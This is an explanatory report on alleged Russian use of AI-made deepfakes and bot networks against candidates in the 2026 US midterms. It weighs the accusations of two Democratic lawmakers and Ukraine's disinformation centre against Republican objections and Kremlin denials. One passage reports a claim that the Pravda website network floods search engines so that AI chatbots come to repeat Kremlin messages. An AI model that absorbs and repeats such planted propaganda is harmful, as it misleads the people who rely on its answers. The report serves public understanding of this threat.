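# Russia's covert use of AI against candidates in the 2026 US midterm elections

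## The 2026 midterms, the accusers and the accused

In the autumn of 2026, two senior Democrats in the US Congress, several private research groups and a Ukrainian state agency accused Russia of running a covert online campaign against candidates in the US midterm elections. The material was mostly short video, much of it made with generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Some clips were deepfakes, which show real people appearing to say or do things they never said or did. Russia has previously denied meddling in US elections, and its embassy did not immediately respond to the new accusation, according to *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* (Landay, 2026, Reuters).

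### What the election decided

Midterms fall halfway through a president's four-year term. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and about a third of the 100 seats in the Senate. President Donald Trump's Republicans held both chambers before the election. Reuters/Ipsos polls showed Democrats leading nationally by high single digits to low double digits, which raised their hopes of taking the House and possibly the Senate. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) also described Republicans as at risk of losing both.

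Ukraine, then in its fifth year of full-scale war with Russia, had a direct interest in the outcome of the midterms because Congress funds military aid and can write sanctions into law. Landay reported that in the weeks before 21 October, Trump had eased economic sanctions on Moscow and increased the pressure on Kyiv to stop fighting. The more supporters Ukraine had in Congress, the harder it might be for Trump to continue this shift in Russia's favour.

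David Tafuri, a lawyer and former State Department official, made the same point from Russia's perspective in 24 Канал's *Вибори для них критичні* (2026), an interview for a Ukrainian news channel. He thought the Kremlin understood that a new balance in the two chambers could bring Ukraine more help. Tafuri was inferring this from Russia's interests and had no inside knowledge of decisions in Moscow, but the reasoning has a precedent. Before the 2022 midterms, according to a New York Times report excerpted by Political Wire, a Russian effort targeted Democrats in the Senate races in Ohio, Arizona and Pennsylvania, on the calculation that Republican majorities could help Russia in the war.

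All this makes a Russian campaign in 2026 plausible, but it cannot show who made a particular video. Russia's motive is also consistent with attacks either on Democrats as a party or on Ukraine's supporters in both parties.

### The four Americans

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Jim Himes, a Democratic representative from Connecticut, is the ranking member, or most senior minority-party member, of the House Intelligence Committee. Their posts give them access to secrets that most members of Congress never see, but also limit what they can say in public. When they spoke to reporters on 21 October about a classified report on foreign threats to the midterms, they withheld most of the detail.

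Rick Crawford, a Republican from Arkansas, chairs the House committee on which Himes sits. Warner and Himes had requested their briefing from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Clayton holds an appointed post in the Trump administration, not a party office. He was fairly new to it; as late as 2 July, Himes and Carson (2026) had addressed a letter to an acting director. In it, Himes and André Carson, a fellow Democrat, raised reports of cuts among the career analysts who produce joint assessments of foreign threats, including threats to elections.

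CNN (2026) reported in January that the federal government had already cut other election-protection work by November 2025. These cuts may help explain why so many of the public warnings in 2026 came from opposition lawmakers, private firms and a foreign government.

### Influence and interference

US officials distinguish influence operations from election interference. An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what people in another country believe or how they vote, and it is covert when the sponsor hides its role. Officials use "election interference" more narrowly than it is used in ordinary speech, to mean an attack on the voting process itself. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Interested Parties Memo on Election Security* (2026) classifies disinformation and efforts to undermine confidence in US democracy as influence, and altering ballots, vote counts or voter registration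 as interference. Hack-and-leak operations, in which intruders steal private documents and publish them, also count as influence because the break-in doesn't affect the votes.

A fake news report under CNN's logo that accuses a Senate candidate of corruption is an example of influence, whereas deleting names from a county's voter roll so that registered voters are turned away at the polls is interference. Warner's memo adds that manipulating the vote on a large scale without being detected would be very difficult, because the United States has no single election system to attack. On 21 October Himes told reporters that there was no sign that any country had the capability or the intent to interfere, but that there was "a pretty robust influence environment".

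An influence operation can spread a false story about interference without access to any voting machine. One of the messages Himes attributed to the Russians was that Americans should not trust their voting machines.

Others use "interference" more loosely. In July 2026 a bipartisan group of lawmakers asked the administration to study Russian tactics in Moldova and Armenia, and *Ross Leads Lawmakers in Calling for Federal Review of Russian Election Interference*, from Congresswoman Deborah Ross's office, groups disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks under "interference". The European Union's standard term, "foreign information manipulation and interference", covers much of what American officials would call influence. A headline about Russian "interference" in the midterms may therefore refer only to videos on social media.

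### Three strengths of attribution

Attribution is a finding about who is behind an operation, given with a stated degree of confidence. Private analysts mostly base it on evidence that anyone can collect online, such as accounts posting in sync, reusing images, or repeatedly promoting the same obscure outlets. *Same Schmitz, Different Day*, a report by the threat-analysis company Graphika on a campaign around the 2022 midterms, notes that the accounts had begun to promote entities publicly linked to the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Graphika treated this as evidence linking the campaign to people from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that Prigozhin financed. Intelligence services can also use intercepted messages and human sources, which they seldom make public.

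Three phrases recur in reports of such findings, and they make claims of rising strength.

"Linked to Russia" does not necessarily mean that the Russian state was involved. Michigan Public's *This is what Russian propaganda looks like in 2024* (2024) reports that NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, connected 167 websites posing as local US news publishers to a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow. That finding does not establish whether anyone in the Russian state paid for the sites or even knew of them.

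An accuser who says an operation is "run by a Russian agency" is blaming a particular state body. *Beyond the Battlefield* (2026), a joint study by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) and Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation (CCD), reports a finding that points to one. Ukraine's security service has connected several anonymous channels on the messaging app Telegram to the 85th Main Special Service Centre, a unit of Russian military intelligence. To refute such a specific claim, Russia's defenders would have to show that the unit had no part in the channels.

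Describing a campaign as "ordered by the Kremlin" is a stronger claim still, because it means that the political leadership gave the instruction. The US Treasury made a claim of this kind in March 2024, when it sanctioned two Russian companies, Social Design Agency and Structura, over a campaign known as Doppelganger. The Treasury said they had acted "at the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration".

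The 2026 accusations fall at different points on this scale. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of New York Times reporting, says that Graphika attributed one set of fake videos to a "Kremlin-linked" network called Matryoshka, or Operation Overload. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) cites researchers who link a second network, Storm-1516, to Russian military intelligence. The strongest wording came from classified US assessments, which, according to NV, concluded that the Kremlin had "authorized" a new digital influence campaign. Authorising a campaign is close to ordering one, though a government can also approve a plan that someone else proposed. The reported conclusion also concerns a campaign as a whole, so linking a particular video to the Kremlin's decision takes separate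 evidence.

### The record since 2016

Declassified US assessments have found Russian influence operations online in every federal election cycle since 2016, according to NV. The Senate Intelligence Committee produced a bipartisan account of the 2016 election, with the work led at its close by the Republican Marco Rubio and by Warner; Worthy News' *Senate report details ‘counterintelligence threat’ posed by Russian influence campaign* describes a final volume of 966 pages. The parties have since quarrelled over parts of the record. Tulsi Gabbard, as Trump's director of national intelligence, declassified a House Republican report that called some of the Obama administration's published intelligence on 2016 "potentially biased" or "implausible"; Graham's *Warner on latest Gabbard Russia hoax nonsense* records Warner's angry reply. In 2024 intelligence officials judged Russia the most active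 of three foreign powers trying to sway voters, ahead of China and Iran, and said that it was using AI tools to boost Trump and denigrate Kamala Harris, as GZERO Media's *How US adversaries are messing with the election* reported. An official who briefed reporters that October said Moscow also aimed to erode support for congressional candidates who favoured helping Ukraine, according to Fortune (2024). Shortly before that vote, a Russia-linked network released staged videos, including one of an election worker ripping up ballots, and the US government moved quickly to debunk them, according to Tuquero (2024), in *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day*. The 2026 campaign looked to US officials less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones.

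### Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation

The Centre is a small Ukrainian state office. The National Security and Defence Council, which coordinates security policy under the president, decided to create it on 11 March 2021, and President Volodymyr Zelensky enacted the decision by decree, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelensky enacts NSDC decision to create Center for Countering Disinformation*. A second decree, of 7 May, set out how it works. The Centre answers to the Council, whose secretary directs it, and the president appoints and dismisses its head on the secretary's proposal. Kyiv Post's *Zelensky approves regulation on Center for Countering Disinformation* puts its staff limit at 52. Its legal task, as quoted by the news agency UNIAN, is to counter existing and projected threats to Ukraine's national security and national interests "in the information realm".

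From the start, Kyiv also presented the Centre as a service to its allies. In the Office of the President of Ukraine's *The Center for Countering Disinformation should become an international hub* (2021), Andriy Yermak, then head of that office, describes the plan to ambassadors from the G7 countries and the heads of the EU and NATO missions. The work became more combative after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Oleksii Danilov, secretary of the National Security and Defence Council of Ukraine, called the media landscape "a war, a fierce war" at the Centre's press conference in December 2023, according to the Council (2023). The Council's website, where the government is describing its own office, credits the Centre with helping to block thousands of disinformation channels and expose agents of influence, and quotes its head, Andriy Kovalenko, as saying that it constantly exchanges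 information with 65 institutions, including NATO.

The Centre often passes on other people's research when it comments on Russian activity abroad. In October 2025 it announced on Telegram that Russia had stepped up its information attacks on the United States with the help of AI. According to Ukrinform's *Russia intensifies information attacks on US using artificial intelligence*, the evidence came from NewsGuard and concerned Pravda, a network of more than 150 websites that had published over 3.6 million items in a year. The Centre argued that this mass of text pollutes search engines and AI models, so that chatbots begin to repeat Kremlin messages. In March 2026 it relayed a report by the EU's diplomatic service, which had counted 540 cases of foreign information manipulation in 2025 across some 10,500 channels and websites. Kohanets covered that announcement in *Russia Scales Up Disinformation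 Operations with AI, New Report Shows*.

The Centre also does original research, chiefly on what Ukrainians themselves see. For its half of *Beyond the Battlefield*, it monitored material from January 2025 to May 2026 about Ukraine's bid to join the EU. It found 244,000 publications with a total of 1.39 billion views, and 2,660 sources that showed signs of inauthentic behaviour, such as synchronised posting.

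The Centre's language varies with the setting. In a Telegram statement in October 2025, it said flatly that Russia had built the Pravda network. In a joint study with the EU eight months later, it placed Pravda sites within a wider "Russia-aligned" infrastructure and noted that this infrastructure had not yet been formally attributed. This difference is one reason to read the Centre's short public statements with some care. Another is that the Centre belongs to a government that is at war with Russia and depends on American support. Neither reason makes its statements false, but when the Centre repeats an American finding, it endorses the finding without adding new evidence.

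### Timeline, September to November 2026

Most of the dates come from Meduza, NV and Matishak, and from InternetUA's *Росія намагається вплинути на розстановку сил серед прихильників України* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Politico's reporting.

- Early September: Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, warns of AI-generated videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appear to urge people not to vote for Democrats.
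- Mid-September: Matryoshka posts videos about Democratic Senate candidates on X and Bluesky, in two waves within a week.
- 18 September: The New York Times reports the classified assessments that the Kremlin has authorised an influence campaign.
- Mid-October: X announces that it has removed more than 13,000 accounts connected with Russian, Chinese and Iranian disinformation campaigns.
- 16 October: Bloomberg reports that fake engagement is inflating the view counts of Russian bots' posts on X.
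- Week of 19 October: The classified report on foreign threats to the midterms reaches Congress.
- 20 October: Videos on X baselessly accuse James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault; researchers attribute them to Storm-1516.
- 21 October: Warner and Himes tell reporters about the classified report.
- Week of 26 October: The House Intelligence Committee is due to receive a further election-security briefing, which Crawford arranged.
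- 3 November: Election day.
- Also in November: The Centre says that Russia ran a covert campaign, using AI tools, to discredit pro-Ukraine candidates of both parties.

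## The case made by Ukraine's Centre and two Democratic lawmakers

Together, the accusers' claims describe a single campaign approved by the Kremlin. Its operators allegedly spread false stories online about many subjects at once, some to discredit candidates and others to make Americans doubt their institutions and voting machines. They allegedly used AI to spread the stories faster and target them more precisely, attacked politicians in both parties who supported Ukraine, and hid Russia's involvement.

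The New York Times reported the Kremlin's approval in September, Warner and Himes described the methods and the targets in October, and the Centre made its own accusation in November.

The best reason to believe the accusers is that the finding came from US intelligence agencies, which work under Clayton, a Trump appointee. A finding that Russia was trying to hurt Democrats helped neither the president's party nor his softer line on Moscow, so the agencies had more reason to play it down than to invent it. But almost everything the public knows about the October report comes from two Democrats, whose party could gain from the accusation in the midterms.

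### The roundtable of 21 October

Thirteen days before the vote, Warner and Himes told reporters on Capitol Hill that their access to intelligence had improved under Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). As Democrats, they had little to gain from praising a Trump official, so the remark is some evidence that they had seen the agencies' assessments.

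Himes described an effort with no single message. According to Matishak, he said the Russians were "kind of throwing everything out there" to create "a sense of chaos and anarchy". Vlasti.net, a Ukrainian news site that summarised Politico's article the next day, reported that he compared the effort to a carnival. The false stories ranged from attacks on American institutions to doubts about voting machines. Such a campaign can work without persuading anyone of a particular story, because a voter who believes none of them may still decide that nothing about the election is reliable.

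Warner was more definite about the targets, saying that Russia was "going after Democrats" and had spread disinformation to undermine them in every election cycle since 2016. The declassified assessments support his claim that the operations were regular, but NV's summary of them leaves out whom each operation was meant to help.

According to Landay, both men said the campaign was the same kind of online misinformation that the agencies had tracked in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Himes called Moscow's conduct "the same old, same old". This makes the accusation easier to believe, since the public has to accept only that Russia continued what it was already doing. It also makes the campaign sound less alarming than some later headlines did.

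AI was the newer element. Warner said that, according to the classified report, Moscow was using AI tools to spread its stories faster and to target Americans more precisely. Precise targeting is harder. Anyone with a video generator can make clips more quickly, but targeting also requires some knowledge of which Americans are likely to respond to which story, and a way to reach them. Landay, Matishak and Vlasti.net give no examples from the report of faster spreading or more precise targeting.

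Matishak wrote that both lawmakers hedged on how explicit the Kremlin's actions had been, but suggested that Russia was using American support for Kyiv as a wedge issue (one that divides a country or party), as it had in 2022. Vlasti.net relayed a firmer account from Politico, which said the Russians were targeting any politician who supported Ukraine, Democrat or Republican. Reporters at the same event therefore gave different accounts of which party was the target.

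The report also covered other countries. Himes said that China was again trying to influence Americans, and that Iran and North Korea were active too. He described China's efforts as "extremely targeted", in contrast to Russia's habit of trying everything. According to Vlasti.net, the lawmakers singled out Russia because of the scale of its activity.

### No sign of hacking

Warner and Himes also said that, as of late October 2026, the agencies had found no evidence that Russia had tried to break into election infrastructure or the computer networks of political campaigns. Messages stolen from a campaign can give an influence operation real material to work with. In 2016, investigators tied Russian intelligence officers to cyberattacks on the Democratic National Committee and on the email of Hillary Clinton's campaign, as the Ukrainian news digest h.ua recalled in its report on the roundtable.

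The lawmakers had a domestic reason to stress the point, because both feared that Trump would contest an unfavourable result by claiming that foreigners had hacked the vote. According to Matishak, they had wargamed several scenarios, including one in which the president seized on an isolated or even fabricated piece of intelligence. They had asked Clayton and John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, to be available on Election Day in case Trump made unsupported claims. Himes might then be unable to discuss classified details, but he could at least say on television that no briefing supported the president. He said this would not end the crisis but would be "the first step".

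The roundtable warned voters about Russian disinformation and put on record, before vote counting began, that the agencies saw no foreign attack on the count. Both messages suited the Democrats, so the statement about hacking doesn't prove the speakers were neutral, even though it made the Russian threat sound smaller. It does limit the accusation, because the two best-informed accusers alleged an influence operation and explicitly said there was no evidence of anything worse.

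### What the lawmakers held back

Himes told reporters that he and Warner could give no details of the misinformation because the material was classified. They named no candidate whom the report identified as a target. Warner mentioned James Talarico in Texas and Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator seeking re-election in Georgia, as victims of fake advertisements made with AI, but Landay makes clear that he was citing news reports, so his remark doesn't indicate whether the classified report mentions either man.

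The agencies may have been referring to the videos that researchers had found online, to other videos, or to none in particular. The published accounts of the roundtable also omit how confident the agencies were, which Russian body they held responsible, and what kind of evidence they relied on. An intercepted order from Moscow would deserve far more weight than the public posts that private researchers study.

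The White House and Clayton's office did not immediately respond to Landay's requests for comment, so the agencies neither confirmed nor corrected the Democrats' account. Crawford's spokesman accused Warner and Himes of releasing details selectively, which implies that the details came from the report. Even if the two men quoted it accurately, they could have distorted its findings by leaving out a judgement that the campaign was small, or that another country's work worried the agencies more.

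### The Kremlin's approval

The claim that the Kremlin authorised the campaign predates the roundtable by more than a month. According to NV's summary, the New York Times reported on 18 September that the campaign aimed to spread content on social media and deepen divisions among Americans. The newspaper drew on the assessments, current and former officials, and disinformation researchers.

This report strengthens the case because the finding had left the intelligence agencies independently of Warner and Himes, before either man spoke. The officials also described foreign powers with conflicting aims, which is hard to dismiss as a Democratic talking point. InternetUA, summarising the same article, says that American officials expected Iran to make its own attempt. In August, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had disclosed a network of accounts linked to Iran, some of whose AI-made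 content attacked Republicans. The officials thought China was working more cautiously than Russia or Iran.

Still, the September article and the October report should not count as independent findings, because both go back to the same agencies and perhaps to the same intelligence. It is also unclear whether the October report repeated the conclusion about the Kremlin's approval. Neither Landay nor Matishak records such a statement by either lawmaker, and Matishak's remark that the lawmakers hedged about the Kremlin's actions suggests some caution on this point.

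The September article also seems not to have claimed that Russia chose its targets for their support of Ukraine, the point that later mattered most in Kyiv. Neither NV nor InternetUA mentions this claim in its summary of the article, though both write for Ukrainian readers and would have had every reason to include it. In the public record, the claim that this campaign singled out Ukraine's supporters in both parties appears to begin with the roundtable of 21 October.

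### From the classified report to Kyiv

The accusation passed through several hands before the Centre made it, and new evidence entered at only some of them.

The intelligence agencies supplied the original finding and any secret material behind it, and Warner and Himes chose which parts to describe. Their endorsement of the finding carries some weight because they had access to it, but the only further facts they offered were the press reports about Talarico and Ossoff.

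Reuters, Politico and others reported the same conversation, so their agreement shows that the lawmakers said these things, but not that the report was right. According to Vlasti.net, Politico also drew on other sources for Graphika's attribution of the Talarico videos to Storm-1516 and X's removal of thousands of accounts. These items add information, but about particular videos and accounts rather than the contents of the classified report.

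Ukrainian media picked up the story within hours, almost entirely from Politico, whose article described what two politicians said was in a secret document. H.ua based its article on reports by two other Ukrainian outlets, ZN.UA and Ukrinform, which had relied on Politico.

News outlets reported the details differently. Vlasti.net quoted Warner as saying that Moscow uses AI to spread and target its stories, while h.ua wrote that Moscow "probably" does so. In intelligence work, "probably" expresses a level of confidence, but the two summaries don't show whether the word came from the report, Warner or a translator. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that Russia was preparing a campaign and that politicians who support Ukraine "may" come under attack, while most other outlets described a campaign already under way. Focus, another Ukrainian outlet, mentioned AI and fakes in its headline.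 The Russian service of The Moscow Times attributed the accusation to "Congress", although it came from two Democratic lawmakers.

The largest jump, from a general statement about a campaign to a claim about particular clips, came on 23 October, when Meduza ran a headline crediting US intelligence with finding that Russia was behind the celebrity deepfakes. Two days earlier, Himes had said he could not discuss specific material. Russia may well be behind the clips, but the support for that claim comes from the researchers who studied them, and the public remarks of Warner and Himes add nothing to it.

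The Centre was the last to make the accusation, in November. Ukrainian readers had seen every element of it by 22 October: the secrecy, the AI tools, and the pro-Ukraine candidates in both parties. In that accusation, the Centre identified no candidate, network or Russian agency, any of which might have indicated that the discovery was its own. The accusation matches Politico's version of the roundtable so closely that repetition is by far the most likely explanation.

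It would also be usual for the Centre to repeat another organisation's findings. In Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare*, for example, it passes on research by Sensity AI, a deepfake detection company. Sensity had identified more than 1,000 synthetic videos, which its researchers described as parts of a modular system with different messages for different audiences, such as the futility of resistance for soldiers.

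The Centre's statements are more specific when it has evidence of its own. Ukrinform's *Russia expands disinformation campaign on migration in Ukraine* reports that the Centre analysed the sources spreading manipulative stories about migration. It found networks amplifying the same content at the same time and tied them directly to the 85th Main Special Service Centre, a Russian military intelligence unit. Other analysts can test that claim by checking the posts and the connection to the unit. A comparable statement on the midterms would have to list accounts that attacked American candidates, show how they acted together, and explain what linked them to Russia. Without such details, the November statement can't independently confirm what Warner and Himes said.

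Private researchers provided better corroboration. *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) reported on 23 October that people who track influence operations saw Kremlin-backed groups returning to tactics from earlier elections, in the United States and elsewhere. These researchers don't depend on the classified report, so their work supports the broad claim that Russian operations were active before the vote. It supports the claim about motive less well, because a fake video shows whom its makers attacked but seldom why.

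### Ukraine's interest and its experience

Kyiv had good reason to want the accusation heard. A story in which Russia secretly attacks Ukraine's friends makes those friends look principled and makes their opponents look as if they benefit from foreign help. The version in which Russia targeted both parties was especially convenient, because Ukraine needed votes from both and had to keep dealing with a Republican president. A Ukrainian agency that accused Russia of helping Republicans would have risked offending people whose support Ukraine needed. This doesn't show that the Centre slanted its statement, but it could explain why the Centre found Politico's account more appealing than Reuters's.

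The Centre also doesn't try to sound neutral. In August 2026 its website carried Slychko (2026), *How the kremlin manufactures faith in «elections» through anti-American propaganda*, an article on Russia's parliamentary elections. The article leaves "russia" and "kremlin" in lower case and puts "elections" in quotation marks. The Centre writes as a wartime agency addressing an enemy, and readers shouldn't expect it to state its degree of confidence in each claim, as an intelligence assessment would.

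Ukraine's Centre has, however, had more practice with Russian disinformation than most institutions. The EU's diplomatic service counted 112 incidents against Ukraine in 2025, about a fifth of the cases it recorded and more than against any other country, according to UNN's *Russia is increasing the scale of AI-powered attacks*. The service also chose the Centre as its partner for a study.

The Centre also seems willing to report findings that don't suit its case against Russia. When it publicised the EU's figures, it included the finding that only about 30% of the recorded cases could be attributed to Russia. Many of the remaining sources were unidentified, though the EU's analysts thought a substantial part of this "grey area" might belong to Russian networks.

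This experience makes the Centre a good judge of whether Russia uses the methods Warner and Himes described. It has seen AI-made video and different messages for different audiences during the war. It is much less able to know which American candidates Russia chose to attack, or why. For information about the Senate races, it had to rely on Washington like everyone else, unless Ukrainian intelligence had given it something it could not publish.

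## Republican objections, Russian denials and the question of who should warn voters

A spokesman for Republican Rick Crawford said Warner and Himes had selectively released details of the classified report. According to Vlasti.net, he called this a gross breach of trust at best and an obvious attempt to deceive the American people at worst. He also complained that the Democrats readily publicised what Russia was doing but hardly mentioned China. Vlasti.net and InternetUA both summarised Politico's article, and neither reported that he denied Russia was running a campaign.

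### The case against Warner and Himes

The objection is stronger than the spokesman's short statement made it sound. Less than two weeks before an election, two members of one party chose which parts of a secret report to describe to reporters, and the part that made headlines presented their own candidates as the victims. Voters could not check the description, and a Republican who had read the same report and thought it was described lopsidedly could not correct the account without revealing more of the report.

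The intelligence committees work only if the agencies give them candid material and each party trusts the other not to campaign on it. If members summarise secret findings for the press in October, the agencies have a reason to tell them less next time.

Republicans also had 2020 in mind when they heard Democrats warn about Russia. That October, 51 former intelligence officials signed an open letter about emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the Democratic presidential candidate's son. They wrote that the release of the emails looked like a Russian operation, but admitted they had no evidence of Russian involvement. None has emerged since, and news organisations later authenticated many of the emails. The two warnings are only partly comparable, because the signatories were guessing from outside government, whereas Warner and Himes were describing a current assessment by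 agencies that answered to a Trump appointee.

The two men were "selective", as anyone publicly summarizing a classified report would be, but the charge of deceit is much weaker. CBS News reported in *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026) that Himes said Russia was also focusing "in a bipartisan way" on people who had been aggressive on Ukraine. A politician who wanted voters to see Democrats as the only victims would have left that out.

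According to InternetUA, Himes said that Crawford had arranged a committee briefing on election threats the week before the roundtable, and that another would follow. These meetings informed lawmakers but not voters. The obvious remedy for a selective public account is a fuller one, but the spokesman doesn't ask for that in either summary of his remarks.

### China, Iran and North Korea

The complaint about China is harder to judge, because reports differ slightly on the little that the lawmakers said about other countries. Matishak reported China's targeted efforts as a finding of the assessment. Landay quoted Himes as saying there was "no reason to believe" that China had not been making such efforts, which sounds more like an assumption than a finding. Warner told reporters that the Chinese operations were selective and aimed at local races, according to CBS News.

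Iran's role is even vaguer. CBS News listed it among the countries already running influence efforts, but the only detail it reported from Warner was that Iranian actors were "looking at disruption in Europe", which has no clear connection to the midterms. Accounts of North Korea's role conflict. Matishak included it among the powers already trying to influence Americans, while CBS News put it in a "grab bag" of other actors that were still considering whether to act.

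The lawmakers replied that they had singled out Russia because its effort was the largest. That is a reasonable basis for emphasizing it, but size is a poor measure of effect. A few hundred votes can decide a local race, so a small operation aimed at one could matter more there than thousands of posts about national politics. Crawford's spokesman could be right that China deserved more attention even if everything Warner and Himes said about Russia was accurate. Knowing how much weight the report gave each country would settle the argument, but that remains secret.

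Republicans were already interested in China. In a prime-time address in July, Trump cited newly declassified intelligence about China's acquisition of American voter data as grounds for worry about election security. The White House said the data included nonpublic records, though CBS News found it unclear how much was publicly available. Nothing Trump released showed that Beijing had changed votes or results. In *Declassified China intelligence fails to back up Trump's false claims*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the material added detail about how China collects voter data but did not change the agencies' rejection of his claims about the 2020 election.

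The White House had also published selected parts of the classified record to support a political argument, and the Democrats had objected in much the same terms that Crawford's spokesman later used against them. On 2 July, after press reports that a declassification was coming, Himes and Carson called it "a transparently partisan political exercise" and asked that the committee see the full intelligence first. Each party wanted the whole record when the other was choosing what to release, but Trump, unlike Warner and Himes, had the authority to declassify everything relevant.

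### Moscow's denials

Russia's fullest denial of 2026 came in July, in response to Trump rather than the Democrats. Trump had named Russia, along with China, Iran and North Korea, as a threat to the American election system. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov replied that Russia had in no way influenced US elections and resolutely rejected all such accusations, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). Another state outlet, Sputnik, reported the broader claim that Russia had never interfered in any country's internal affairs in *Russia Rejects Accusations of Interference in Electoral Processes in US* (2026).

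Peskov supported the denial by saying that US investigations had already concluded that Moscow did not influence the campaign. In fact, the Senate Intelligence Committee documented a Russian influence operation in 2016, and the intelligence agencies found that Russia had tried to help Trump in 2020. US agencies have repeatedly found no foreign tampering with the vote, so Peskov could have cited them accurately if he had denied only interference in the narrow American sense, but he denied influence.

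He also said that Trump was relying on anonymous and unproven information from American intelligence. This is a better point, and it applies equally to the classified October report, which outsiders have to take on trust. It does not apply to the work of private researchers, whose evidence is mostly public.

Russia's statements in the autumn had less substance. On 8 October, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that Russia, unlike the West, did not interfere in other countries' elections, according to the business newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Her accusation against the West is irrelevant to whether Russian operators made videos about American candidates. The Russian embassy did not immediately answer Reuters on 21 October.

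On the eve of the vote, Peskov called the midterms an internal American matter that Moscow was following closely, "like the whole world". RIA Novosti also quoted him as saying that Trump would serve out his term and pursue his own foreign policy. The remark plays down how much Russia had at stake. But on 5 November, after what she called a convincing Democratic victory, Zakharova said the new Congress would certainly affect Washington's foreign policy, and accused Congress of an "anti-Russian consensus" and of openly sabotaging attempts to repair relations, according to the state broadcaster's news site Vesti (2026). Her words confirm that Moscow saw Congress as an obstacle and so had a motive to interfere, which few people doubted, but they are not evidence that it ran a campaign.

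A blanket denial is weak evidence because Moscow would issue one whether or not it was responsible. A useful rebuttal would explain specifics, such as who controlled a given set of accounts.

### The response from Clayton's office

The administration said very little about Russia. A spokesperson for Clayton's office told CBS News that since his confirmation in July, Clayton had made clear to the leaders of both committees that he was available "24/7 on any issue". A CIA spokesperson said John Ratcliffe was responsive to the committees that oversee the agency and would remain available as appropriate. CBS News also asked the White House for comment but published no reply.

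Both statements responded to the lawmakers' request to be able to reach the two officials on Election Day. Neither confirmed or disputed the finding about Russia, or accused Warner and Himes of revealing secrets. Clayton's office could have rejected a badly wrong summary without disclosing anything, so its silence slightly supports the lawmakers' account, though it may simply have preferred to stay out of a quarrel between the parties.

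### From public warnings to closed briefings

In 2024 voters could get this information from intelligence officials instead of relying on two opposition politicians. As the election approached, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence repeatedly briefed reporters and said that Russia favoured Trump and Iran favoured Harris. When a staged video purporting to show ballots being ripped up in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, began to spread, the office publicly blamed Russian actors the next day, together with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their election systems.

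The Trump administration took much of this machinery apart in 2025:

- In February Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Her memo said this would free resources for more pressing priorities and end the risk of "further weaponization".
- Also in February, CISA put employees who had worked on election disinformation on leave. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had told senators that the agency had strayed far from its mission.
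- In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation, which he accused of spending millions to silence and censor Americans.
- In August Tulsi Gabbard announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the part of her own office that coordinated intelligence on such operations. She argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere and that the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech.

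The censorship argument comes from a dispute over officials who contacted social media companies about Americans' posts. Many conservatives believed these contacts pressured the companies into removing lawful opinions. That complaint is serious, but it applies poorly to warnings like the one the agencies gave about the Bucks County video. When officials publicly say that a foreign government made a clip, they don't remove it, and Americans remain free to share it or to disbelieve the officials.

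In several respects the work did not continue after the cuts, although it should have if Gabbard was right that other offices were already doing it. The law requires a report on foreign threats 180 days before a federal election, which in 2026 fell on 7 May. On 2 July Himes and Carson wrote that the report still had not come. By then their committee had received one briefing on the midterms, which was for staff only. The intelligence agencies' joint assessment of foreign threats to the 2024 election, dated 21 January 2025, was also still secret, although the law calls for publication within 60 days of the end of an election cycle. In late October Warner and Himes said that Congress was still waiting for the reports due 120, 60 and 30 days before the vote.

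Staff shortages may not be the whole explanation. Warner blamed the attitude of Gabbard and of Bill Pulte, the acting director who followed her, and said they had "zero interest in complying with the law here". In September 2025 he and Alex Padilla, a Democratic senator from California, had already raised the concern that Gabbard might have told the agencies to stop disclosing foreign attempts to interfere in elections, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025). Himes worried more about lost skills. He thought loyal analysts could still do a lot, but that the government would have "a huge problem" without people who could detect technical intrusions.

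Matters improved somewhat under Clayton. At his confirmation hearing in July, Democrats on the Senate committee feared that he would use the post to undermine election security (Burnett, 2026, *National Intelligence nominee Jay Clayton faces questions over potential election interference*). But by October, Warner credited him with trying to repair some of the failures.

On 15 October, intelligence officials tried to give some election officials a closed briefing, the first in more than two years, but had to postpone it because they could not set up a secure connection. InternetUA, summarising The New York Times, reported that an American official hoped to hold it the following week. Such briefings usually offer background rather than intelligence that calls for immediate action, so the delay probably did little direct harm, though it shows how far the briefing routine of earlier elections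 had lapsed.

The channels that remained in October 2026 were thus mostly closed to the public. Private researchers did much of the public warning, and they could be as fast as the government had been in 2024. Graphika published its attribution of one set of fake videos the day after they appeared, and Bond reported that several other research groups agreed. But when a county election official has to rebut a false story, a federal agency's backing carries more weight than a company's.

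### Whether a warning helps

The argument for warning voters is that they are the operation's targets. Someone who knows that a foreign government is circulating fake news reports about a candidate can examine the next report more carefully. A warning also gives journalists a reason to check a story before repeating it.

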